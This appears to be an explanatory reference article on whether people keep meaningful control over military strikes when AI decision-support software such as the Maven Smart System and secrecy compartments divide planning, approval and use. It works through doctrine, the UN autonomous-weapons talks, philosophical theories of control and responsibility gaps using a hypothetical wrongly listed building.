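# Human control of military AI when planning, approval and use are divided

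## How a military strike decision is divided, and how secrecy divides it further

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack, selecting a means of attack and checking the result. In a large armed force, no single person does all of it. Intelligence analysts keep records on places and people, planning staffs turn some of those records into proposed targets, lawyers and weapons specialists review the proposals, a commander approves them, and a crew that may be hundreds of kilometres away launches the weapon. These people and offices are the links in a chain of authority, and all of them must act before force is used.

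Over the past decade, AI software has taken over a growing share of the work in the middle of this chain. Much older secrecy rules prevent many of the people in the chain from seeing one another's work. Together, the software and the secrecy rules raise the question of whether people still control a decision when none of them can see all of it.

### From a record to a launch

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for operations that combine several armed services, divides the American version of the process into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

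A strike decision starts with the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in an operation. The commander sets objectives and priorities based on guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense, and decides whether to delegate any later approvals.

Target development comes next. Staff study the adversary as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and identify the sites each system depends on. For every potential target they open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds intelligence, planning and legal information. The site then moves through a series of lists, starting as a nomination and becoming a candidate once staff have gathered enough information about it. A board or similar body then validates it by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how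 troops may use force). Only validated targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some kinds of attack on them are prohibited. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

Before validation, the commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet a candidate target. The doctrine advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not keep up. Vetting is meant for sites that the commander considers easy to mischaracterise or that may serve civilians as well as troops, so a site that raises no suspicion is the least likely to be vetted. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander.

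Specialists then match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since superseded, built the estimate around five questions:

- Has anyone positively identified the target?
- Are there protected people or objects within the weapon's reach?
- Would another weapon or method of attack spare them and still do the job?
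- How many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
- Is the harm excessive for the military gain, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The 2015 edition reworded the question on identification to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the estimator's job. Elsewhere it makes accurately locating and identifying targets an inherent responsibility of everyone from intelligence analysts to weapons operators. In practice, the estimator takes a target others have identified and works mostly on what surrounds it. Under the same instruction, the imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but a footnote adds that this limit does not set a standard for refreshing the intelligence database. An estimator can therefore have a recent photograph of a building but a very old judgement about what the building is for.

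The land, air and sea components of the force then nominate targets for a given period, staff merge the nominations into one prioritised draft, and the commander approves, rejects or amends it. The commander usually approves targets as a list, after a briefing that summarises the plan. By then the targeting staff have condensed each target's folder into a short brief, so the commander relies mainly on summaries of the original evidence. If expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the target goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The command's senior lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law and the rules of engagement throughout but does not make the decision.

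Once the list is approved, tasking orders go out to units, which plan the mission in detail. They should check that the target still matters and that its location is right. The crew then fires the weapon. In the final stage of the cycle, analysts assess whether the weapon hit, what it did to the target and anything nearby, and whether to strike again.

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which allows time to plan. Dynamic targeting handles targets identified during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours, and compresses the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrine applies the same general standards to both, but allows for a dynamic target's description to be less detailed when the weapon is launched.

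### Where the software enters

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that militaries have used computers to help with such work since the 1970s. Software of this kind is called a decision-support system. It gathers information and recommends targets or courses of action, but leaves the formal decision to a person. The paper separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, since the two can go wrong in different ways. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sorts the uses by whether the output describes a situation, predicts what will happen or prescribes what to do.

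The Maven Smart System does nearly all of this in one place. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir is the main contractor. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one on the user's map. The user picks a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user can order the strike and watch the result from the same screen. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let analysts ask questions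 in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

Maven is used in the doctrine's stages of target development, weapon matching, force assignment, execution and assessment. Staff used to carry information between these stages by hand, across what the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, counted as eight or nine separate systems. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, now use Maven, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics and budgeting. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* said that Maven comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews in the strike chain. They also said that preparing lists of proposed targets took hours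 in past conflicts, but that much of this work took minutes before the 2026 war with Iran.

The number of people involved also shrinks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. The comparison is between an exercise and a real invasion, and it measures output per person rather than the quality of the targets. Still, even a much smaller reduction would mean that fewer people handle each target before it is approved.

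Military leaders reply that people still make the decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026. How much else people do depends on how a command sets up the software. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company that the workflow can run automatically except that a person approves the target, after which the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Bode's objection to the usual talk of a "human in the loop" applies here, because such talk focuses on the end of the process and draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation.

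Speed adds to the worry, but one popular figure overstates what is known about it. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, divides the seconds in a day by the 1,000 strikes widely reported for the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that one person made the decisions one after another, starting on the first day. But staffs work in parallel, and many targets have been on file for years, so a person could have spent more or less than 86 seconds on each target.

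### Labour, authority and knowledge

People who disagree about human control of such a process are often talking about different divisions within it.

Division of labour means that different people do different tasks. An analyst describes a site, a weapons specialist chooses a bomb, and an estimator works out the blast. The War on the Rocks essay describes a British arrangement that divides labour between advisers. A lawyer considers whether the force could strike a target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Both inform a decision that someone else makes.

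Division of authority concerns who may decide. Only a few acts in the chain change what the force may do, and the person whose approval permits a particular strike is its authoriser. Authority can move without the work changing. For example, a joint force commander can delegate approval of the target list to a subordinate while the same staff continue to prepare it.

Knowledge is divided by who is allowed to know and who actually knows. This division need not match either of the other two. An analyst may know a site better than anybody but have no say over whether to attack it, while the person who authorises the attack may know the site only from an entry in a briefing.

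Maven mainly changes who does the work and who knows what, while authority on paper stays where it was. Admiral Cooper's assurance can therefore be true without establishing how much of the analysis a person did or what the authoriser knew when approving the strike. Critics who answer that the machine "decides" describe a change in who or what does the analysis as if it were a change in who may give the order.

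### Need-to-know, compartments and special access programmes

When people divide up work, each of them knows only part of it, because nobody has time to read everything. Before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, an analyst had noted changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Secrecy adds deliberate barriers to sharing information.

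The United States sorts classified information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do. A clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to one of these levels, but the person must also have a need-to-know. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, defines this as an official finding that someone requires specific information for an authorised government task. For example, a colonel who plans supply routes would not be entitled to learn the name of an agent in a foreign ministry, even with a Top Secret clearance.

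Some secret information is restricted further, to a group of people specifically cleared for it, called a compartment. Others may not see the information, however high their clearances. Intelligence agencies use compartments mainly to protect their sources and methods. Members sign agreements and receive a briefing when they join, and they may not discuss the contents with anyone who lacks the same access, even colleagues in the same office.

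A special access programme is a secret US programme with tighter rules on access and reporting than ordinary classification imposes. Under the 2009 order, only a few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, may create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. The Defense Department runs these programmes for weapons development, intelligence and operations, and has separate duties to report on them to Congress.

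Militaries have good reasons to limit who knows what. Spies and careless officials can give away only what they know. An enemy who learns of a wiretap changes telephones, and one who learns how a new weapon works starts developing a defence against it. A raid that leaks in advance can kill the people who carry it out. But secrecy may also exclude somebody who could have corrected a mistake. American practice has shifted between these two concerns. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised the need-to-know habit and urged agencies to share more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst, leaked hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files that she could access because they were widely shared.

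In a strike, a compartment may cover the target intelligence, the weapon, or the whole operation. If the intelligence source is secret, a reviewer can read the conclusion but not the evidence. If the weapon is secret, an estimator outside the compartment cannot work out its blast. If the operation is secret, some of the usual reviewers may not know there is anything to review. The rules can also be secret. An index of instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) marks the instruction on approving sensitive targets as secret, and the one on "special technical operations", a label for planning with closely held capabilities, as secret and not releasable.

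Software that joins 179 sources on one map does not remove these barriers, because it should show each user only what that user is allowed to see. Its developers have tried to speed up sharing with allies. CSIS reports that Maven includes a tool that tracks foreign disclosure rules and sends releasable intelligence to partner networks.

### The people outside the chain

Oversight is scrutiny of the chain by people outside it who can demand answers or change its rules. Of these people, civilian defence leaders are the closest to the chain. In the United States, the President and the Secretary of Defense set the limits within which commanders act, and they become part of the chain whenever a sensitive target needs their approval.

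Inspectors general work within a government department but independently of the officials they examine, auditing programmes and investigating complaints. Legislatures approve spending, write laws and can call officials to testify. Courts can try soldiers for crimes and hear claims from victims, but American judges have avoided reviewing the choice of targets. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the government had wrongly linked the factory to terrorism. The court held that the Constitution leaves such judgements to the elected branches.

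Most of this scrutiny comes after a strike, and all of it depends on access. An inspector or legislator without access to a programme has the same difficulty as a reviewer inside the chain who lacks it.

### A wrongly listed building

Suppose a building stands beside an army barracks. Years ago, an intelligence analyst recorded it as a military storehouse. The record is wrong, because only civilians use the building. When war begins, the building is proposed as a target. A target officer, a lawyer, a commander and a launch crew must each let the strike go ahead before a missile hits the building. All of them are competent and mean well.

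Under procedures like the American ones, their positions would be roughly these.

| Link | What this link does | What it can normally see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target officer | Builds the folder and puts the building forward | The database record, recent imagery, the software's recommendation | What the analyst relied on years ago, unless the record includes it |
| Lawyer | Advises whether the strike would be lawful | The building's stated function, the estimate of civilian harm, the rules of engagement | Independent evidence of who uses the building |
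| Commander | Approves the strike, and so is the authoriser | A prioritised list, a summary of the plan, the lawyer's advice | The evidence behind each entry, unless the commander asks for it |
| Launch crew | Fires the missile | Coordinates, weapon settings, timing | Often the building itself, and the reasons for choosing it |

How much a crew knows about the target varies with the weapon. A drone crew that watches the building for an hour may see people walk in with shopping, while sailors who launch a cruise missile from far out at sea cannot. American doctrine also encourages commands to give unit planners the reasoning behind their targets, so a well-supported crew may know more than the table shows.

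The error also affects the legal review. The lawyer is asked whether the force may destroy a military storehouse, given the expected harm to people nearby. The lawyer may well say yes, which would be the correct answer to that question. But the estimate of harm has the same flaw. It counts civilians in the neighbouring houses, but the record gives the estimator no reason to count any inside the storehouse. A system like Maven would show the word "storehouse" on every screen where the building appears, because every screen draws on the same record.

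So far everyone has been allowed to see everything, and any of the four reviewers could find the mistake by asking the right office the right question. Now suppose the analyst's entry rests on a report from a secret agent, and the target officer does not have access to the compartment that holds it. The officer can see only a note in the folder that a sensitive source confirms the building's function, and cannot find out how old the report is or whether the agent ever went inside. Suppose also that a special access programme has been filming the street for another purpose, and its footage shows civilians arriving at the building every morning. The programme's staff do not know that the building is on a target list. Neither the analyst nor the four reviewers know that the footage exists, so none of them can ask for it.

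## What makes human control meaningful

A commander approved the strike on the wrongly listed building, and three other people could have delayed it. If control only means that a person takes part, the strike was under human control at four points. Yet none of the four knew what the building was, so their involvement did not protect the civilians inside.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into use because of this gap between taking part and having influence. It means that the people involved in a use of force can shape or stop the outcome, not just formally approve it. Governments and philosophers disagree about what this requires, and most of them developed their views with a different kind of machine in mind than software that proposes targets.

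### A phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. In 2013, the British organisation Article 36, which campaigns for limits on weapons, began to call for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

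Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff then developed the idea for diplomats. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) begins with two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. The second premise applies equally to software that leaves the last step to a human.

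They treat the word "meaningful" as a marker that governments still have to agree how much control is enough. Their own list of what control needs has four parts:

- technology that is predictable and reliable, and transparent enough for its user to question
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting in which it will work
- timely human action, with the potential to intervene in time
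- accountability to a certain standard

Roff and Moyes accept that different people will handle different parts of human control, such as maintaining the equipment or gathering information about where it will be used. They ask that somebody be able to intervene, and that investigators be able to identify that person if they fail to do so.

Roff and Moyes place control at the tactical level, the lowest at which somebody must make a legal judgement, because the law of war attaches its duties to each "attack". In their view, an order from a commander who directs a whole campaign does not count as control over the attacks within it. This is hard to reconcile with American deliberate targeting, in which a joint force commander may approve a long list of targets after one briefing. Either that approval counts as a separate judgement on every target, or the whole list counts as one "attack". Roff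 and Moyes warn against defining an attack so broadly, because the wider an attack becomes, the less its commander can know about any one place in it. They were concerned with roaming weapons, but a long list limits what a commander can know about each target in the same way.

### The American wording

The United States had its own formula before Article 36 began its campaign. The Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive on autonomy in weapons, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, it kept that sentence but changed "shall" to "will", which an official attributed to the house style guide, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The organisation's more serious complaint was that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines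 it.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, since the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's surroundings. That is partly reasonable. A gun that protects a warship from incoming missiles has seconds to fire, usually over open water, whereas planners may have weeks to study a building in a city. But if the standard sets no minimum, a commander cannot use it to tell that a particular approval fell short. Tan considers "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous. That is true of the phrase alone, but Roff and Moyes list elements of such control and specify that they apply to each single attack.

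The requirement in the American sentence also applies to the weapon's design. A weapon can meet it if an operator could exercise judgement, even if the operator on duty lacks the time or facts to do so. When the Pentagon announced the 2023 version, it listed a separate requirement that people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons do so "with appropriate care". A draft defence bill for 2027 would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee wants the department to ensure that personnel actually exercise the judgement, although the draft keeps the word "appropriate".

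When a chain includes decision-support software, the scope of the Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* matters more than the adjectives it uses. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, it may cover the missile that hits the wrongly listed building, but it does not cover the database and targeting software that presented the building to everyone as a storehouse.

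The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition is about control over software, so a program that accurately passes on a false record is controllable if somebody can watch it and switch it off.

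Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense that month about the risks of a hurried update, asking how the department would limit the danger if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no published update had been found by late November. The 2023 text may still have been replaced, because the department does not announce every change of this kind. The memorandum calls for a classified annex.

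In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without telling the public, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public edition dates from 2018. According to the report, a new chapter describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, since the official's describes present practice and the chapter's a possible future. But the change would be large, because a strike that would otherwise wait for approval could go ahead if the officer monitoring it was distracted and didn't object.

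### What the UN talks decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Another allows people and machines to interact in various ways at various stages of a weapon's life, so it does not specify the stage at which humans must exercise judgement.

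A group of government experts later drafted possible rules that referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and keeps the flexibility of the American wording. The group eventually agreed on elements for an instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to turn those elements into law. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

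The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November, after a night of negotiation, without that mandate. Its members agreed to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that draws on The Guardian and the Associated Press, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits and that the United States also declined to support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors were enough to block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant step but admitted that it fell short of the Secretary-General's hopes.

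No binding international rule yet sets a level of human control over autonomous weapons. Even the protocol that the campaigners wanted would have covered only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It probably would not have applied to the strike on the wrongly listed building, because a commander approved that strike.

### What philosophers have proposed

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered the most influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their paper adapted this view to systems made up of people, devices and organisations, and set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

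The tracking condition requires the system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many people and devices stand between a human and the final effect. If the facts give people a good reason to hold fire, the system should hold fire.

The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects because of their role.

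In the running example, the relevant reason is that civilians use the building. The chain responds to the building's database entry, and would have stopped if the building had been listed as a clinic. One false entry does not show that the system fails to track reasons, because tracking depends on whether information about the building's actual use could have reached the database. In the first version of the example it could have, because any of the reviewers was free to ask. If the footage of civilians is instead held in a special access programme whose staff have never seen the target list, the information cannot reach the people making the decision. Tracking then fails because of how the organisation is structured, even if everyone in it is careful.

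Tracing is harder to apply. The commander knows who will get the blame, but may have only a rough idea of how the software works or how old its records are. An engineer may know the software's weaknesses but never learn of this strike. The condition calls for one person with both kinds of understanding, and a divided chain tends to split them between different people. Such a chain could still meet the condition if "in a position to understand" covers a commander who can ask for a briefing. But on that reading, almost any chain with a commander at the top will pass.

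Steven Umbrello (2021) combines this theory with a description of how armed forces work. He distinguishes an operational level, where military planning and procedure limit what a weapon may do, from a design level, where engineers build a system that meets the tracking and tracing conditions. He argues that when control is secured at both levels, even "full" autonomy is no longer a special problem. This fits the view that control is spread over a whole organisation, which bears on who is responsible when each person holds only a part. One weakness is that operational staff can rely on the software to flag doubtful records while its engineers rely on staff to check them, so each group can regard the other as the safeguard.

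Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini prefer a graded model. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) they ask a human to do three jobs: to act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, to be someone who can answer for the result, and to ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. How much control this requires depends on the mission, the surroundings and the weapon. They adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

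1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks with nobody involved.

They would make the higher degrees of human control the default and have states agree on exceptions, for example for systems that shoot down incoming munitions. The scale is useful for describing software. Maven works at about step 2 when its user picks from a map of detections. The more automated workflow that Rozouvan described is at step 3, and the future described in the new American doctrine looks like step 4 or lower. But the scale measures who selects the target, and the error in the storehouse strike came before that selection. If a target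 officer had found the building in the old database and proposed it without any software, the strike would have scored at the top of the scale and killed the same people.

All these accounts allow for a person to exercise control early. Nathan Wood, the lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, makes this his main point and argues that limits set beforehand can be enough. Gunners cannot call back a shell once they have fired it, but armies do not regard artillery as out of control, because the gunners chose the place and time. A commander who confines an autonomous weapon to a particular area, period and class of target has likewise decided much of what it will do.

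Limits like these depend on information that may be wrong or go out of date. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. In the running example, the limit was "strike only validated targets". Every person and machine in the chain kept to it, but it gave no protection against a mistake already in the target list. Prior limits can therefore amount to control when the person who sets them knows the situation on the ground and the conditions hold until the weapon arrives.

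A 2026 proposal would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The new term fits military practice better in one respect, because a general commands a brigade without controlling each soldier's movements and is still answerable for what the brigade does. The legal doctrine of command responsibility builds on this relationship. But the commander in the example was in command throughout, since the orders were clear and everyone obeyed them. The new term would therefore help only if "meaningful" covered what a commander has to know.

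### Three tests

Under all these theories lie a few requirements that one can put to a particular person at a particular moment. The three tests below are this reference's own summary, and none of the authors above states them in this form. A person has meaningful control over a use of force to the extent that, while it can still be stopped, that person has:

- **knowledge** of the facts that bear on whether it should go ahead
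- **capacity**, meaning the time and ability to judge those facts
- **authority** to stop the act, which others in the chain will respect

The need for knowledge follows from Roff and Moyes's call for accurate information and from the tracing condition, which requires understanding. Capacity matters because the person at the "fire" button may have a screen full of data and no chance to think about it. Authority is needed to meet the tracking condition, because if a good reason to hold fire reaches someone whose objection changes nothing, the system has not responded to that reason.

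This section deliberately leaves accountability, the last element on Roff and Moyes's list, out of its criteria for meaningful control. The prospect of punishment can make people more careful, but a court can also punish someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. It therefore makes sense to establish what people could have done before asking who should answer for the harm.

A person needs all three together. An analyst who has watched a street for a month has no control over a strike there if they cannot stop it. A minister who can veto the strike but has only a one-line summary may know too little to use the veto wisely, except by chance.

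### The building again

Applied to the running example, where nothing is yet hidden in a compartment, the tests give these results.

| Link | Knowledge | Capacity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target officer | Fails: trusts an old record that is wrong | Passes if there is time to look into the record | Partial: can decline to put the building forward, but cannot cancel an approved strike |
| Lawyer | Fails: has the stated function and no independent evidence of it | Partial: can judge the law, but depends on others for the facts | Fails: advises and does not decide |
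| Commander | Fails: sees a summary built on the record | Depends on the length of the list and the time allowed for it | Passes |
| Launch crew | Fails: may have only coordinates | Fails for a distant missile crew, who have almost nothing to judge | Partial: can physically withhold the launch, but has no general power to overrule the order |

All four people fail the knowledge condition because they all depend on the same entry. Only the commander clearly meets the authority condition. In this version, it is fair to conclude that the commander simply needed to be more curious. How quickly commanders have to approve targets, and whether several approvals make up for one another's gaps, are discussed later.

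With the compartments restored, curiosity no longer helps, because the commander has no reason to ask for footage from a programme that nobody has mentioned. The programme's staff, who filmed the civilians, have the decisive fact, but they do not know it is decisive and they have no say over the strike. The people in this story together have everything that control requires, but no one person has all of it.

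Suppose the old entry had been right and the building was a storehouse. The four people do the same work on the same evidence, and the missile destroys military supplies. The commander's belief about the building is true this time, but nothing in the procedure would have revealed it if it had been false. The strike has a better result, although no one had more control over it.

### Whether the law asks only for lawful effects

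A critic could respond to those two cases that the law of war does not mention meaningful human control. The law exists to protect people, and it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army, describes three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. If armed forces can obey the same rules under different formulas, the formula may not matter much. Insisting on human control could even do harm if a machine acting alone would make fewer mistakes than a tired officer.

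Roff and Moyes reply that compliance alone is too elastic a standard, because terms such as "attack" can be stretched until almost any human decision, however remote, seems to satisfy them. A more direct answer is in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. That duty concerns conduct, so an attacker who skips the checks has broken it even if the target turns out to be a military storehouse. The law therefore requires more than good effects, and because planners and commanders must do the verifying, it presupposes that people can find things out and act on them.

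This does not make the three tests law. A staff can divide the work of verification among many people, and Article 57 does not require any one of them to know everything. A strike may therefore be lawful even if nobody had much control over it, and the objection is right that lawyers cannot simply read "meaningful human control" into the existing rules.

Secrecy makes such cases more likely. Several states declared when they joined the protocol that they would judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Checking the footage was feasible for the state, which owned the camera, but not for the commander, who did not know the camera was there. By that standard, each fact that secrecy keeps from the person who approves a strike reduces what the law can require of that person.

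## Who is responsible when many people each hold a part

After the missile hits the wrongly listed building, the survivors will want to know who was responsible, and everyone involved may have a true answer. The target officer can say that the record was wrong long before anyone opened a folder on the target. The lawyer advised on the facts the staff supplied, the commander relied on the lawyer and the staff, and the crew obeyed an order that looked lawful. In the version with compartments, the people who filmed the street can also say that they never saw the target list.

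A sceptic about human control can build an argument on them:

1. A person controls the outcome of a strike only if that person knows the decisive facts, could change the outcome and can answer for it afterwards.
2. A strike is under human control only if at least one person controls its outcome in this sense.
3. In a chain divided by compartments, nobody meets all these requirements.
4. Therefore, such a strike is not under human control.

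The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must dispute at least one of them. The three tests already include knowledge and the power to stop the act. The sceptic also wants someone who can answer for the outcome, and philosophers have long argued about whether large organisations contain such a person.

### Many hands and no hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. Thompson thought the common responses distort the idea of responsibility. Blaming whoever is at the top would mean condemning the commander in the running example even if the commander had done everything a careful person could. Blaming the organisation as a whole would mean also blaming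 an officer who had objected to the strike.

Thompson preferred to examine officials one at a time, asking whether each person's conduct contributed to the result (the causal criterion) and whether the person acted knowingly and freely (the volitional criterion). Each criterion has its own excuses. A launch officer who says that another crew would have fired anyway offers a causal excuse, while a lawyer who says that nobody mentioned the age of the record offers a volitional one. Thompson asked when such excuses remove responsibility and when they only reduce it.

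If everybody has a complete excuse, the result is a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which nobody can fairly blame any individual. Some philosophers call it a responsibility void. Naumov and Tao (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that "responsibility gap" can also refer to harm done by something that is not a moral agent, such as an AI system. But where people still approve every strike, a gap is more likely to come from the way they divide the decision.

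The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a committee can produce a gap in responsibility even when its members know what they are doing. Suppose three reviewers vote on three questions about a target, and the strike goes ahead if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| Reviewer | Is the site military? | Is the civilian harm acceptable? | Is the strike needed now? | Does this reviewer favour the strike? |
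|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The strike goes ahead |

All three reviewers oppose the strike, yet each question passes by two votes to one. Pettit thinks the group can be responsible for such a decision even though none of its members is. This view may help victims seeking compensation from a government, but it does not identify a person who controlled the decision.

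Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, replied that both Thompson and Pettit had given up on individual responsibility too quickly. In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. Reviewer A had this opportunity because A could have stopped the strike by voting "no" on civilian harm as well. Pettit finds a gap only because he assumes that members must vote sincerely. Duijf and Van De Putte have since examined whether gaps can arise even when insincere voting is acceptable.

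This reply to Pettit is less convincing for a targeting staff than for an ordinary committee. Specialists owe their commander an honest answer to the question they were asked, so an insincere vote is a poor example of a reasonable alternative. A lawyer who doubts the intelligence can say so, but should not tell the commander that the expected harm is excessive when it isn't. In the American process, however, a commander decides on the strike as a whole instead of adding up majority votes, which removes this particular route to a responsibility gap.

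### Who could have changed the outcome

A measure from computer science helps separate what people caused from what they could have expected. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. An act that did not cause the outcome has a degree of zero.

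If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any other voter could change the result alone, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any of the six who voted for them could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1.

A chain in which everybody must approve is like the 6–5 vote. Any one refusal would have stopped the strike, so each of the four people in the running example has a degree of responsibility of 1. The measure does not divide a fixed quantity of responsibility, so adding a fifth compulsory reviewer would leave the first four at 1 and give the fifth a degree of 1 as well. The analyst who made the false entry years ago also has a degree of 1 if a correct entry would have kept the building off the list. The lawyer's position is less certain because a lawyer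 only advises, but the lawyer's approval counts as a cause if the commander would have heeded an objection.

The measure also limits the launch officer's excuse that somebody else would have fired, because a second crew that fires reduces the first crew's responsibility without removing it. Suppose two crews launch at the same building, their missiles arrive together, and either missile would have destroyed it. Each crew's launch would have been decisive if the other had held fire, so k is 1 and each crew has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

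When a strike needs every approval, several people in a divided chain can each stop it, so the sceptic cannot claim that nobody is able to change the outcome. Secrecy does not remove their power to stop the strike, but they lack a reason to use it.

### What each person could have expected

Chockler and Halpern account for ignorance with a separate measure, the degree of blame. This is the average of an act's degree of responsibility across all the situations the person considers possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

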